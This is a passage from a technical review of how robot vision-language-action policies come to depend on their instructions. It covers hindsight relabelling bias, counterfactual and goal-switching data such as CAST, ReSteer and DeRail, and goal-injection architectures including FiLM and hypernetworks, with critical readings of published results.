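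Stitching adds goals at A but no new actions there, so it doesn't create contrast where there was none. If a policy already responds to its goal at the junction, stitching extends it to starting points from which nobody recorded the full route. There is no ready-made measure of distance between sentences, so applying the method to a VLA would require another way to decide when two trajectories meet.

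### When chance decides the outcome

Hindsight labels are biased when the same action can have different results. Suppose a quick grasp of the right-hand cup works 20 per cent of the time and a careful one 60 per cent, and the old policy grasped quickly 90 times and carefully 10 times. Relabelling gives the goal "holding the right-hand cup" to the 24 successes, 18 quick and 6 careful. A policy cloned from them grasps quickly 75 per cent of the time, although the careful grasp works three times as often. The 72 failed quick grasps are relabelled with goals like "empty hand", so they no longer count against the quick grasp.

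Relabelling biases a Q-function too. If the robot was trying for that cup in all 100 runs and the algorithm stores each run once with its original goal and once with its outcome, the quick grasp has 36 successes in 108 examples for that goal. Its estimated success rate is 33 per cent, not 20. Relabelling therefore requires that the new goal leave the dynamics unchanged and that the choice of goal not depend on chance events in the run. Goals drawn at random from the rest of the data come close to meeting the second condition, but goals the robot did not reach bring little reward. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' tests, random drawing was the only one of four sampling rules that failed to solve pushing and lifting reliably.

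Collecting new data reduces the bias. If the robot samples its grasps from the cloned policy and retrains on the new successes only, the share of quick grasps falls from 75 per cent to 50 and then 25. A robot that always takes its most probable action would never correct the bias, because it would grasp quickly every time. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the error from relabelling vanishes as the share of runs that need relabelling goes to zero. In their experiments, learning was much slower when a fixed policy collected all the data. For fixed datasets, *How Far I'll Go* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2022) avoids relabelling and trains the policy to match the states that an imaginary expert would visit if it could jump straight to the goal.

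Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO have a further bias even in a deterministic world, because the robot chose its actions under the old instruction $g$ but the update treats them as if it chose them under the new instruction $g'$. The exact correction is the product of the ratio $\pi(a \mid o, g') / \pi(a \mid o, g)$ over the current and all earlier steps, where $o$ is the camera observation. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$ and the largest tenth of the products carried 68.7 per cent of the total weight, so a few trajectories dominated each update. Training with the exact correction did worse than plain GRPO. Xu and colleagues instead use only the current step's ratio and accept the remaining bias. This ratio had a median of 0.94, so at a typical step changing the instruction hardly changed the probability of the recorded action.

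## Adding demonstrations of other goals from the same state

If every demonstration takes the same action in a state, relabelling goals cannot make the policy depend on the goal there, so the training set needs a second action. Counterfactual data add one by pairing an already recorded state with a different goal and the correct action for that goal. In the cups example, suppose 50 demonstrations pass through +0.5, halfway to the right-hand cup, and all of them continue to the right. A policy that ignores its instruction there has no extra loss. Adding five examples that start at the same point with the goal "left" and move left raises the extra loss from ignoring the goal to 0.305 nats, 44 per cent of the maximum.

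A person can record those five examples by steering the robot, but someone would have to do it for every state and goal that matters. Generating examples automatically is hard because the obvious source of actions is the policy itself, which has never learned to follow the new goal from that state.

### Branching off recorded trajectories

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, get the missing actions from a second policy that only has to follow very simple commands. They applied the method first to navigation, using existing recordings that came without instructions:

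1. A rule cuts each trajectory wherever the robot's heading changes sharply, and names each piece as one of six atomic moves: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, receives frames from the trajectory and writes instructions that the robot could have been carrying out. A second pass removes any that contradict the sequence of atomic moves. The remaining instructions are hindsight labels.
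3. The team trains an atomic policy, which takes a camera image and the name of a move and generates an eight-step action chunk.
4. At each boundary between two pieces, the vision-language model proposes other instructions that the robot could have followed from there, and names the atomic move that each one calls for.
5. The atomic policy generates a chunk for each proposed move from the recorded image.
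6. The team adds each image, new instruction and generated chunk to the training set, and trains a VLA on the whole.

For example, if the recorded robot turned right into a hallway, the model might propose going to a door on the left, with "turn left" as the move. The atomic policy can turn left there even if no recorded robot did, because left turns occur in many other places in the data. Its commands also come directly from the recorded motion, so they predict the action closely.

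After filtering, the navigation set had 16,000 trajectories, 65,000 hindsight labels and 86,000 counterfactual chunks. For manipulation, the team used Bridge, a public dataset of 60,000 robot-arm trajectories that already have instructions. Subtasks such as "pick up the corn" replaced the six moves, and an existing policy trained to follow such commands generated the actions, producing 500,000 counterfactual examples.

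Glossop and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on mutual information. Let $o$ be the observation, $\ell$ the instruction, $a$ the action chunk and $\ell^a$ the atomic command. If the command depends on the instruction only through the action, then

$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \ge I(\ell^a;\ell \mid o) = H(\ell^a \mid o) - H(\ell^a \mid \ell, o).$$

The first entropy is large when many different moves occur at the same observation, and the second is small when each instruction determines its move. With four equally frequent instructions that call for four different moves, the bound is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. If two of the four call for the same move, the bound falls to 1.04 nats. With six atomic moves, it cannot exceed $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats, however many instructions the model writes.

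The bound guides the method only loosely. The procedure doesn't compute or maximise either entropy, and the paper assumes that more mutual information in the data will improve instruction following. The inequality also requires the command to be recoverable from the action. This is true for recorded motion, where the rule derives the command from the trajectory, but in the generated examples the command comes first, so it is true only if the atomic policy follows the command. The bound also doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. If the vision-language model consistently wrote "left" for "right", both entropies would stay the same, but the trained robot would turn the wrong way.

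### What the generated branches achieved

Glossop and colleagues compared their VLA with an identical one trained only on the hindsight labels. Each model tried 27 navigation instructions five times, across an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park. They also tested a baseline without the counterfactual training, in which a vision-language model chose atomic moves at run time and the atomic policy executed them. The table shows successes out of 45 trials for each kind of instruction.

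| Instruction | Counterfactual data | Hindsight labels only | Moves chosen at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object ("the orange chair") | 24 | 7 | 7 |
| Keep moving along something ("the white wall") | 27 | 2 | 8 |
| Move relative to something ("to the left of the chair") | 17 | 14 | 11 |

In total, the model with counterfactual data succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for the model without it. The paper's text reports a gain of 27 per cent, but its results for individual tasks give a gain of 33 percentage points.

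The gain on relative instructions is small because of one landmark. When told to pass to the left or right of a pillar, the model trained on hindsight labels succeeded in all ten trials, while the model trained with counterfactual data succeeded in two. So the first model did follow some instructions, and adding counterfactual data made it worse at following them. Five trials per instruction are too few to explain why.

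On a real arm, the team ran six manipulation tasks ten times each, with and without distracting objects on the table. Without distractors, the scene alone is nearly enough to identify the task, and the two models performed about equally well, with 35 and 32 successes out of 60. The counterfactual data therefore did not visibly hurt performance on ordinary tasks. With distractors, the paper reports totals of 35 and 19, although its six individual results for the first model add up to 32.

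Three of those tasks were to put a mushroom in a pot, on a cloth or on a plate. With distractors present, the standard model succeeded in 0, 0 and 8 of ten trials per task, which is consistent with a policy that favours the plate regardless of the instruction. The model with counterfactual data succeeded in 8, 2 and 4. It responded to the pot instruction but succeeded half as often as the standard model on the plate task.

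### Wrong, ambiguous and indistinguishable examples

Many of the generated labels are wrong. Eleven people judged 440 of the navigation labels and accepted about 60 per cent of the hindsight labels and 70 per cent of the counterfactual ones. The vision-language model usually recognised the objects but often misdescribed how the robot moved relative to them. Some generated chunks would probably have ended in a collision. The trained robot still avoided obstacles well and followed instructions far better than the model without this data, so the method tolerates a good deal of label noise. A consistent error would probably do much more harm, because mistakes that vary between examples partly cancel in training.

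The same action can be correct for two instructions, so changing the instruction does not always produce a negative example. *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) creates negative examples by pairing a successful action chunk with another instruction from the dataset, and trains a classifier to recognise these pairs as inconsistent. The classifier's score is part of the reward for offline reinforcement learning. To avoid penalising valid pairs, the method excludes instructions that are too similar to the original. When it replaces both the instruction and the action, it treats the result as unlabelled.

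This relabelling needs no new actions and no large model to write labels. Kondoh and colleagues tested it on the changed tasks of LIBERO-PRO, where π0.5 averaged 25 per cent success across the four suites. Offline reinforcement learning without relabelling raised this to 31 per cent, and the full method raised it to 41 per cent. On tests that changed only the appearance of objects, however, success fell from 89 to 80 per cent on one suite and from 90 to 82 per cent on another. Like the negative examples of Chebotar and colleagues, a mismatched pair doesn't show the correct action.

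Correct examples can also do harm. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) wanted to fix policies that replay the trajectory they associate with an instruction, even after the objects have moved. They built the reverse of counterfactual data, keeping the instruction and changing the scene so that it required a different action. In the simulator, they mirrored a scene and the arm's path, replayed the mirrored path, and kept the successful runs.

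Their first attempt mirrored the scenes of one suite from front to back. The main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so the policy had to produce different actions for inputs that looked much the same. Its success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. Mirroring from left to right, or also shifting the objects, restored the success rate. Success could also fall when demonstrations show two goals from the same state, if the policy can't tell the instructions apart, as when "the bowl next to the plate" fits either of two bowls.

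The experiment also shows that such data have a narrow effect. The training instructions always named the bowl, but the destinations varied. When told to use a new destination, the policy carried out the old placement in 3 of 30 trials after training, compared with 29 before. When the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl. Across LIBERO-PRO, the new scenes raised success from 36 to 59 per cent when objects swapped positions, but only from 21 to 28 per cent when the goal changed. Teaching a policy to distinguish objects by name requires pairs of demonstrations in which the named object changes.

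Two other results from the same work apply to any kind of paired data. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations in total, spreading them over four layouts instead of one raised success at unseen positions from 3 to 30 of 40 trials, while success at trained positions fell from 40 to 37. Putting both halves of each pair in the same training update raised success at unseen positions further, to 35. This second change requires no extra data, and on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark whose recordings already contain suitable pairs, it raised the share of runs that completed five tasks in a row from 58 to 76 per cent.

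### Switching goals partway through a task

CAST generates the first eight steps of a new branch but no camera images of what follows, so the policy learns to turn away from the recorded path without seeing the states that the turn leads to. When a person walked in front of Glossop and colleagues' robot, its success rate fell from 63 to 37 per cent, and it often failed to return to its task. They suggest that the missing images may be one reason, and also mention that the model produces only four outputs a second. Kondoh and colleagues have the same problem when training their Q-function, which needs the next observation, so there they replace only instructions, not actions.

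Chen and colleagues fill the gap by executing the new motion. Their method, ReSteer, is designed for instructions that change during a run. To test it, they start a policy on one of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, change the instruction at a sampled step, and record whether the policy completes the new task. They do this for every ordered pair of tasks at many switching times, with ten runs per combination, for about 18,000 runs in all.

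The steerability score is the average success rate. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.252, MolmoAct (another open VLA) scored 0.295, and π0.5 scored 0.403. All three complete the same tasks more than 90 per cent of the time when the instruction stays fixed.

Policies lose most of their dependence on the instruction well before the robot touches anything. Li and colleagues asked π0 and π0.5 to fetch one of two identical bowls, then changed the instruction to the other bowl. Both policies followed the new instruction in all 80 trials when the switch came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later, although the gripper did not close until step 37 to 51. In π0.5, the transmission ratio $\rho$ fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.01 at step 20. By step 10, a linear probe could identify the task from image features computed with a blank instruction. *Causeway* (2026) also found that changing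 the instruction has less effect on the action as the arm approaches its first target.

A policy stops following a change of object earlier in a task than a change of destination. On LIBERO-Goal, Li and colleagues found that π0.5 followed a switch to a different object in 12 of 48 trials at step 20 and 1 of 48 at step 60. When only the destination of the bowl changed, the policy followed the switch in every trial up to step 40. The arm's position indicates which object it is approaching long before it indicates the destination. New demonstrations should therefore start during the approach for object changes and while the robot is carrying the object for destination changes.

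### How ReSteer builds its transitions

To generate a switch from task A to task B, Chen and colleagues divide every demonstration into three stages: before the grasp, carrying, and placing. They take a state from a run of task A, then search the demonstrations of task B for a state in the same stage that a short, smooth motion can reach. The arm moves to that state in a straight line, and the policy continues from there with B's instruction. If the policy completes task B, the whole run becomes training data. The original state now has an action for task B, and each later step has a real observation.

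The team concentrates on states where the policy seems to ignore its instruction, because generating transitions from every state for every pair would take a lot of resources. At each candidate state, they sample 32 action chunks under each instruction and use the differences between instructions to estimate $I(A;G \mid S=s)$, the mutual information between action and goal at that state. They then choose starting states with low values more often. They use the estimate only to select data, but one can also train a policy to increase this mutual information.

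The reasoning behind this is that a policy cannot switch tasks without changing its actions. Suppose that switching between two tasks requires the two action distributions to be at least $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of actions. Then a standard inequality gives

$$I(A;G \mid S=s) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$$

at any state where the policy can switch both ways. A state below this value can't support switching. A state above it might, though the paper describes cases of both noisy and confident wrong responses.

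Averaged over states, the quantity correlated with the measured steerability score at $r = 0.74$ across several models and training sets, and above 0.9 among versions of π0.5, so it is useful for comparing checkpoints of one model without thousands of runs. It is less reliable for choosing states, because low values also occur where the same action is correct for two tasks, such as reaching for a bowl that will go either on the plate or on the stove. In the one real-robot comparison, 50 transitions chosen using the quantity gave 80 per cent switching success, and 50 chosen at random gave 75 per cent.

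In simulation, fine-tuning π0.5 on the generated transitions raised its steerability score by 8.8 points. Fine-tuning on the policy's own successful switches as well, a step called self-refining behavioural cloning, brought the total gain to about 11 points. The largest improvements came at late switching times. Because π0.5 started at 0.403, it still fails roughly half of all switches after the full method.

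The team also built a CAST-style variant by keeping only the first few actions of each generated transition. This variant raised the score by less than the full transitions did, which suggests that the later observations matter. The comparison is fairly well controlled because both versions used the same generator. However, the variant leaves out the vision-language model's labels, so the comparison doesn't show how ReSteer performs against CAST as published.

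### Results on a real kitchen task

Chen and colleagues then tested π0.5 on a real arm in a mock kitchen, with four tasks involving an oven, a bowl and a tea bag. They reported switching success of 7 per cent for the released model, 33 per cent after fine-tuning on teleoperated demonstrations, and 73 per cent after adding ReSteer's transitions. The released model averaged only 21 per cent even with a fixed instruction, so its 7 per cent is little evidence of whether it follows instructions. The more useful comparison is between the other two models, which succeeded on single tasks 90 per cent of the time without the transitions and 85 per cent with them.

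The paper also gives results for five individual switches, which average 40 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 84 per cent for ReSteer, somewhat higher than the headline figures.

| Switch | Stage | Fine-tuned | With ReSteer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close oven → bowl on shelf | before grasp | 0 | 80 |
| Bowl on shelf → close oven | before grasp | 40 | 100 |
| Tea bag in drawer → bowl on shelf | before grasp | 20 | 100 |
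| Bowl on shelf → bowl in sink | carrying | 80 | 80 |
| Close oven → tea bag in drawer | after closing | 60 | 60 |

All of the improvement came before the grasp. The fine-tuned model already switched to a new destination in 80 per cent of trials while carrying the bowl, consistent with Li and colleagues' simulation results. The team did not run the self-refinement step on the real arm.

*DeRail* uses a simpler pipeline than ReSteer's, which it criticises as complex to engineer. It corrects the policy's actions at run time to push it away from competing tasks, keeps the runs that succeed, and fine-tunes the policy on the part of each run after the switch. On a switching benchmark built on CALVIN, π0.5 succeeded in 23.3 per cent of switches before fine-tuning and 57.1 per cent afterwards, with no run-time correction in the final test. Fine-tuning on the same number of successful runs collected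 without correction raised success to only 32.5 per cent. The policy's unaided successes are probably the easy switches, and they may contain little of the redirecting motion it needs to learn.

The gain carried over only partly to later switches that the training runs did not cover, where success rose from 5.8 to 23.8 per cent. On LIBERO-Goal, a second round of collection at later switching times raised success further, so a builder can collect data in stages, starting with early switches and moving to later ones.

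### From one added goal to many

For a single pair of goals, switching data can solve most of the problem. Li and colleagues generated 589 episodes for the two identical bowls, using a teacher that moves the arm towards the new bowl and then hands control back to the policy. Plain behaviour cloning on this data raised π0.5's success rate from 1.2 to 85.2 per cent on switches made after it had committed to a bowl. A version that sent the instruction to the action layers only through a dedicated token reached 92.1 per cent.

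The results are much worse when builders add many goals at once. Hou and Zhao first tested π0.5 on the 59 changed tasks in LangGap. It succeeded in 21.4 per cent of trials on these tasks, compared with 93.8 per cent on the original LIBERO tasks. When the object changed it succeeded in 29.3 per cent of trials, but when the destination changed it failed all 260. These instructions were new from the start of the run, so the failure doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that the policy can switch destinations between tasks it was trained on.

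They then wrote scripted controllers to record demonstrations for some of the changed tasks, and fine-tuned π0.5 on different data mixtures. The percentages below are each run's success rates on the added tasks it was trained on.

| Tasks in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 added task | 3.75 | 90 |
| 5 added, 1 original | 0 | 28 |
| 5 added, 40 original | 0 | 4 |
| 16 added | 26.2 | 6.2 |
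| 16 added, 40 original | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The paper's abstract gives a starting success rate of 0 per cent on the single task. The final rate was 90 per cent, or nine successes in ten trials. That result is almost no evidence about whether the policy used its language instruction, because the training set contained only one task and a policy that ignored the instruction could have scored just as well.

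The fall from 90 to 28 per cent is more informative. Each task had about 50 demonstrations in both runs, and the larger run trained for ten times as many steps, so a shortage of examples per task is unlikely to explain the drop. The obvious difference is that the policy now had to choose between tasks. If the five added tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores the goal could average up to 20 per cent on them, so 14 successes in 50 trials are weak evidence that the trained policy learned to choose.

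Including all 40 original tasks reduced the score to 4 per cent. Hou and Zhao call this dilution, since the added tasks then made up only about an eighth of the demonstrations. With 16 added tasks and no original ones, success fell below the starting point. They argue that the released model had succeeded on tasks resembling its original training, and lost this ability without the original data.

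The model trained on 56 tasks also got worse at the original LIBERO tasks, scoring 85.5 per cent, down from 93.8. On all 59 changed tasks it scored 20.4 per cent, slightly below its 21.4 per cent before training. The 45-task model did a little better on both sets, at 89.5 and 22.8 per cent. A few thousand demonstrations did not give either model a general ability to follow new instructions in familiar scenes.

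Hou and Zhao's experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that current VLAs have a fundamental limitation. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on one consumer graphics card, with eight examples per update, and used the same number of steps for 6 tasks as for 56. Other teams got further with larger shares of contrasting data. ReSteer's training mixture contained three generated examples for every original one, and Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on scenes that required the instruction. It is better to tune the share of contrasting examples in each batch than to let the number of available demonstrations determine it.

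The number of switches to cover also grows quickly, because a scene with $n$ tasks has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Ten tasks have 90 pairs and thirty have 870. ReSteer's full test, with ten runs per switch at each of about 20 switching times, would take 18,000 runs for ten tasks and 174,000 for thirty. If every pair needed as much data as Li and colleagues used, ten tasks would require about 26,500 episodes. That is probably an overestimate, because a policy that has learned to leave one object for another should need less data to learn the next switch, but none of these teams measured how quickly the requirement falls.

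CAST doesn't need to cover every pair of state and goal because its vision-language model proposes only a few alternatives at each decision point, though each proposal requires a query and about three in ten are wrong. When only one or two new demonstrations per goal can be collected, they can also be combined with guidance at run time, as Fang and colleagues do.

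## Choosing how the goal enters the network: concatenation, FiLM and hypernetworks

Contrasting demonstrations penalise a policy that ignores its goal, but the network still has to learn to use the goal, which is usually a small part of its input. OpenVLA-OFT, introduced in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025), turns each camera image into 256 tokens. With three cameras, an instruction of about ten tokens arrives alongside 768 image tokens. How the network combines the instruction with the images affects how easily it learns to vary its actions with the instruction.

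### Five ways to combine a goal with a scene

Let $x$ be a list of features the network computes from the state, and $g$ a list of numbers that encodes the goal. An ordinary linear layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights $W$ and adds a constant bias $c$ to each output. The table gives the formulas for five ways to bring the goal into a layer. The last column gives the number of weights in the goal's pathway for a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs and a goal with 512 entries.

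| Design | Output of the layer | What the goal sets | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | $W[x;g]+c$ | a shift | 0.13 |
| Gated attention | $\sigma(Ag)\odot x$ | a gate between 0 and 1 for each feature | 0.13 |
| FiLM | $\gamma(g)\odot x+\beta(g)$ | a scale and a shift for each feature | 0.26 |
| Cross-attention | $x+\sum_j \alpha_j Vg_j$ | a mixture of goal tokens to add | 0.33 |
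| Hypernetwork | $W(g)\,x+c(g)$ | every weight and bias | 33.7 |

Here $[x;g]$ is $x$ and $g$ joined end to end, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of the goal. The hypernetwork is much larger because it has to output 65,792 numbers for every goal, while FiLM outputs 512.

In cross-attention the goal is a sequence of tokens $g_1, g_2, \dots$, such as the words of an instruction. The state features produce a query $q = Qx$, each goal token produces a key $k_j = Kg_j$, and the weights are

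$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top k_i/\sqrt{D})},$$

where $D$ is the length of the query. The weights sum to 1, so tokens compete. If image and instruction tokens share one attention step and all score equally, ten instruction tokens among 778 receive 1.3 per cent of the weight. RDT-1B, a diffusion policy for two-armed robots with 1.2 billion parameters, avoids this competition by alternating. One cross-attention layer reads the instruction and the next reads the images, a scheme its developers call alternating condition injection.

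### Concatenation sets only the biases

Many goal-conditioned policies simply concatenate. To see what this allows, split the weight matrix into a part $W_x$ that multiplies the state and a part $W_g$ that multiplies the goal:

$$W[x;g]+c = W_x x + (W_g g + c).$$

The bracket does not contain $x$, so it is a bias that depends on the goal. In *MetaSDF*, Sitzmann, Chan and colleagues (2020) conclude that concatenating a code at a layer is equivalent to using a one-layer linear hypernetwork that outputs only that layer's biases. The weights that process the state are the same for every goal.

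Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, give the same derivation and show that FiLM is a restricted hypernetwork too. If FiLM acts on the output of a linear layer $Uz+c$, then

$$\gamma\odot(Uz+c)+\beta = (\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,U)\,z + (\gamma\odot c+\beta).$$

FiLM sets the biases and multiplies each row of the weight matrix by its own number. A full hypernetwork can set each entry separately.

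When the goal changes from $g$ to $g'$, the output of a concatenating layer shifts by $W_g(g'-g)$, which is the same in every scene. With FiLM, the shift also includes $(\gamma(g')-\gamma(g))\odot x$, so it depends on the scene.

### Reaching for the named cup

Suppose a red cup stands at position $r$ on a line and a blue cup at $b$. The goal is $g=1$ for red and $g=0$ for blue, and the gripper should move to the named cup:

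$$a = g\,r + (1-g)\,b.$$

In half the scenes the red cup is at +1 and the blue cup at −1, and in the other half the positions are swapped. Switching the goal from blue to red must change the action by +2 in the first kind of scene and by −2 in the second. One linear layer on the concatenated inputs $r$, $b$ and $g$ changes the action by the same amount in both, so it cannot compute the rule. If both goals are equally common in both kinds of scene, the layer with the lowest squared error outputs 0 every time, leaving the gripper between the cups. It ignores the goal even though the data include both goals for each arrangement of the cups.

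One FiLM layer followed by a sum solves the problem exactly, with features $(r, b)$, scales $(g, 1-g)$ and zero shifts. Gated attention with the same gates gets arbitrarily close, as does cross-attention with the query from the goal and the keys and values from the cups. A hypernetwork can output the weights $(g, 1-g)$ directly.

Stacking layers removes the limit on concatenation. Let $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ be $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the usual step between layers. With both positions between −1 and 1, two such units are enough:

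$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(r+2g-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b+1-2g) - 1.$$

When $g=1$, the second unit is off and the first gives $r+1$, so the action is $r$. When $g=0$, the first unit is off and the action is $b$. The goal still only shifts the biases, but the shifts now determine which unit is on. For goals and scenes with many dimensions, a deep network can approximate the products it needs in a similar way, so if FiLM has an advantage, it is that training finds the solution more easily.

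In this example, FiLM is easier to train at the start. A common version multiplies the features by $1+\gamma$ and starts with $\gamma$ near zero, so the layer initially passes the features through almost unchanged. From there, the gradient raises the scale on $r$ when the goal is red and lowers it when the goal is blue, in both kinds of scene. In the concatenating linear layer with zero starting weights, the gradients from the four cases cancel, because neither the goal nor a cup's position predicts the action by itself. A deeper concatenating network has to find a useful combination of the two by chance from its random starting weights.

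### Adding FiLM to OpenVLA-OFT

Kim and colleagues tested FiLM by removing it. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on ALOHA, a real robot with two arms, a camera above the table and one on each wrist. Without FiLM, the instruction still entered the model as tokens next to the image tokens, but the policies often failed to follow it. The team suspected the policies were relying on spurious patterns in the images.

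Their fix sends the instruction into the image encoders as well. The model averages the embeddings of the instruction, and a separate linear projection for each transformer block turns this average into $\gamma$ and $\beta$. These modify the image features $F$ in the middle of the block:

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta.$$

Each entry of $\gamma$ scales one hidden feature equally across all 256 image patches. The team also tried giving each patch its own scale, which led to poor language following. A likely reason is that scaling a feature can strengthen "red" wherever the red object is, while scaling a patch strengthens one region of the image regardless of what is in it.

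Two of their tasks required the robot to use the instruction. In one, it scooped raisins, pretzels or a mix of almonds and sweets into a bowl, after training on 15 demonstrations per ingredient. In the other, it put a green pepper, a red pepper or yellow corn into a pot, after training on 100 demonstrations per food. The team set up each test scene three times and named a different target each time, so this was a changed-goal test with a chance level of one in three. Half of the pot trials also included bowls not seen in training. The table gives the number of trials in which the robot approached the requested item, converted from the paper's scores.

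| Policy | How the instruction enters | Scooping (of 12) | Pot (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT without FiLM | tokens beside the image tokens | 4 | 8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with FiLM | the same, plus FiLM in the image encoders | 12 | 19 |
| π0 | tokens beside the image tokens | 12 | 13 |
| RDT-1B | alternating cross-attention | 9 | 14 |
| Diffusion Policy | conditions the denoising | 11 | 9 |
| ACT | FiLM in the image encoder | 11 | 8 |

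Without FiLM, OpenVLA-OFT was exactly at chance on both tasks. With it, the policy chose correctly in every scooping trial and in 79 per cent of pot trials. RDT-1B's score of 9 on scooping understates how well it followed instructions, because it failed to pick up the spoon in the other three trials and went to the right container whenever it did pick it up. Kim and colleagues attribute its instruction following to its alternating injection, although they did not test the model without it.

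FiLM improved the policy's choice of object much more than its handling. In the pot task, the policy put the requested food in the pot in 7 of 24 trials with FiLM and 4 without it. With FiLM, the policy chose the right food in more trials, but in most of those additional trials it failed to grasp or place the food.

FiLM makes almost no difference to ordinary success rates. A single policy trained on all four LIBERO suites averaged 97.0 per cent with FiLM and 96.8 per cent without it. The team took this to mean that the model already follows language well in LIBERO. But the team's official LIBERO checkpoints, trained without FiLM, almost never touched the requested object when Fang and colleagues ran them on LIBERO-CF. Neither team tested a FiLM version on LIBERO-CF.

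FiLM did no visible harm on folding shorts and folding a shirt, two tasks where the instruction is irrelevant, and the policy with FiLM got full marks on both. Its main drawback is size. The projections add 456 million trainable parameters to the 397 million the team would otherwise have trained, although the whole model has about 7.5 billion. The paper does not separate FiLM's effect on speed from that of the extra cameras.

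Averaging the instruction's word embeddings also discards word order if the model embeds each word independently of its neighbours. "Put the red cup left of the blue cup" and "put the blue cup left of the red cup" then have the same average, so FiLM modifies the image features identically for both. The model can distinguish them only through the instruction tokens, which keep their order. If new goals will recombine familiar words, the test should include such pairs.

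Published scores for OpenVLA-OFT+ are not all for the same model. Kim and colleagues use the name for the FiLM version, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 42 kinds of disturbance, uses it for a model with extra training data. That model's score of 90.0 per cent under static changes of wording, where the task stays the same, does not measure the effect of FiLM.

### Letting the goal write the policy

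*Hyper-GoalNet* (Zhou, Yao et al., 2025) applies a hypernetwork to robot manipulation with images as goals. The hypernetwork takes encodings of the current camera image and the goal image, and outputs the weights of a small three-layer policy. It builds up these weights through eight rounds of corrections, a procedure modelled on gradient descent. The policy's only inputs are the two latest camera frames and the arm's own state.

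The team trained it by behaviour cloning with hindsight goals, using a random later frame of the same demonstration as the goal image. They added two losses that shape the image encoding. One makes the next state predictable from the current state and action, and the other makes the distance to the goal shrink as the demonstration proceeds.

Hyper-GoalNet averaged 52 per cent success on twelve variants of five simulated tasks, such as putting a capsule into a coffee machine. The best baseline, a transformer called C-BeT that takes the goal as an input to fixed weights, averaged 32 per cent. On four variants of longer tasks, Hyper-GoalNet scored 78 per cent and C-BeT 59 per cent. On a real arm, Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 58 of 60 trials and C-BeT in 21.

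These gaps overstate what the hypernetwork contributes, because the shaped encoding accounts for much of them. On the coffee task, Hyper-GoalNet scored 77 per cent and C-BeT 55, but C-BeT rose to 69 when trained with the same shaping losses. With 150 trials per model, the remaining 8-point gap could be due to chance. Without the shaping, Hyper-GoalNet fell to 31, well below plain C-BeT. The hypernetwork's design also matters, since an alternative called HyperZero reached only 16 per cent on the same task.

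The Hyper-GoalNet paper also tests a policy that concatenates the current image and the goal image. This policy scored zero on all 16 simulated variants, which the paper attributes to overfitting caused by its likelihood-based training. It also differs from Hyper-GoalNet in its loss and its recurrent network, so its failure isn't evidence against concatenation.

None of these experiments measured dependence on the goal. The test layouts and goal images were new, but each image showed the usual outcome of the task, and no trial tested a different outcome in the same scene. A policy can do reasonably well on these tasks without a goal. BeT, the behaviour-cloning transformer from which C-BeT derives, was not designed to take a goal, yet it averaged 45 per cent on three of the variants, against 67 for Hyper-GoalNet. The team did give BeT extra wrist-camera images and a longer history. Zhou and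 colleagues warn that the hypernetwork can generate erratic policies for goals unlike those in the training data.

Hyper-GoalNet runs quickly because the policy it generates is small. It takes 6.3 milliseconds per step on one graphics card, against 13.6 for C-BeT. A variant whose hypernetwork takes only the goal image as input generates the weights once, at the start of a run, and then needs 1.5 milliseconds per step. Its success rates were about the same, at 50 and 80 per cent on the two groups of tasks. With this variant, the hypernetwork has to be rerun whenever the goal changes, or the robot will keep using the weights for the old goal. Training takes about 104 seconds per pass through the data, or roughly 14 hours for the default 500 passes.

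### Hypernetworks in reinforcement learning, and on unfamiliar codes

In reinforcement learning, Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies*, trained a hypernetwork whose input $c$ is a command to achieve a certain total reward. To keep it small, they generate each weight matrix in square blocks, with one shared network producing all the blocks of the hidden layers. A second network $V$ learns to predict the total reward of a policy from its responses to a set of probing states. The hypernetwork $G$ then minimises

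$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[(V(G(c)) - c)^2\right].$$

A generator that ignored the command would produce the same policy every time, and its loss could not fall below the variance of the commands. This objective therefore penalises ignoring the goal, unlike imitation of one task per scene. The trained generator could produce policies for any total reward that had occurred during training, which is direct evidence that its output depended on the command.

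The method matched the final performance of a random-search algorithm on simulated swimming and hopping, and learned faster. Neither random search nor the other main baseline, a standard actor-critic algorithm, takes a command as input, so the comparison shows that a hypernetwork is competitive at reinforcement learning but not that it works better than concatenating the command with the state.

Sitzmann and colleagues compared concatenation and hypernetworks directly, though in a different field. They trained networks to represent the outlines of handwritten digits, with a code for each digit that plays roughly the part of a goal. The code entered either by concatenation or through a hypernetwork that generated all the weights. On new examples of familiar digits, the hypernetwork's error was slightly lower (0.044 against 0.050). Its error was more than twice as high as concatenation's on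 digits absent from training (0.144 against 0.062) and on images that combined three digits (0.284 against 0.137).

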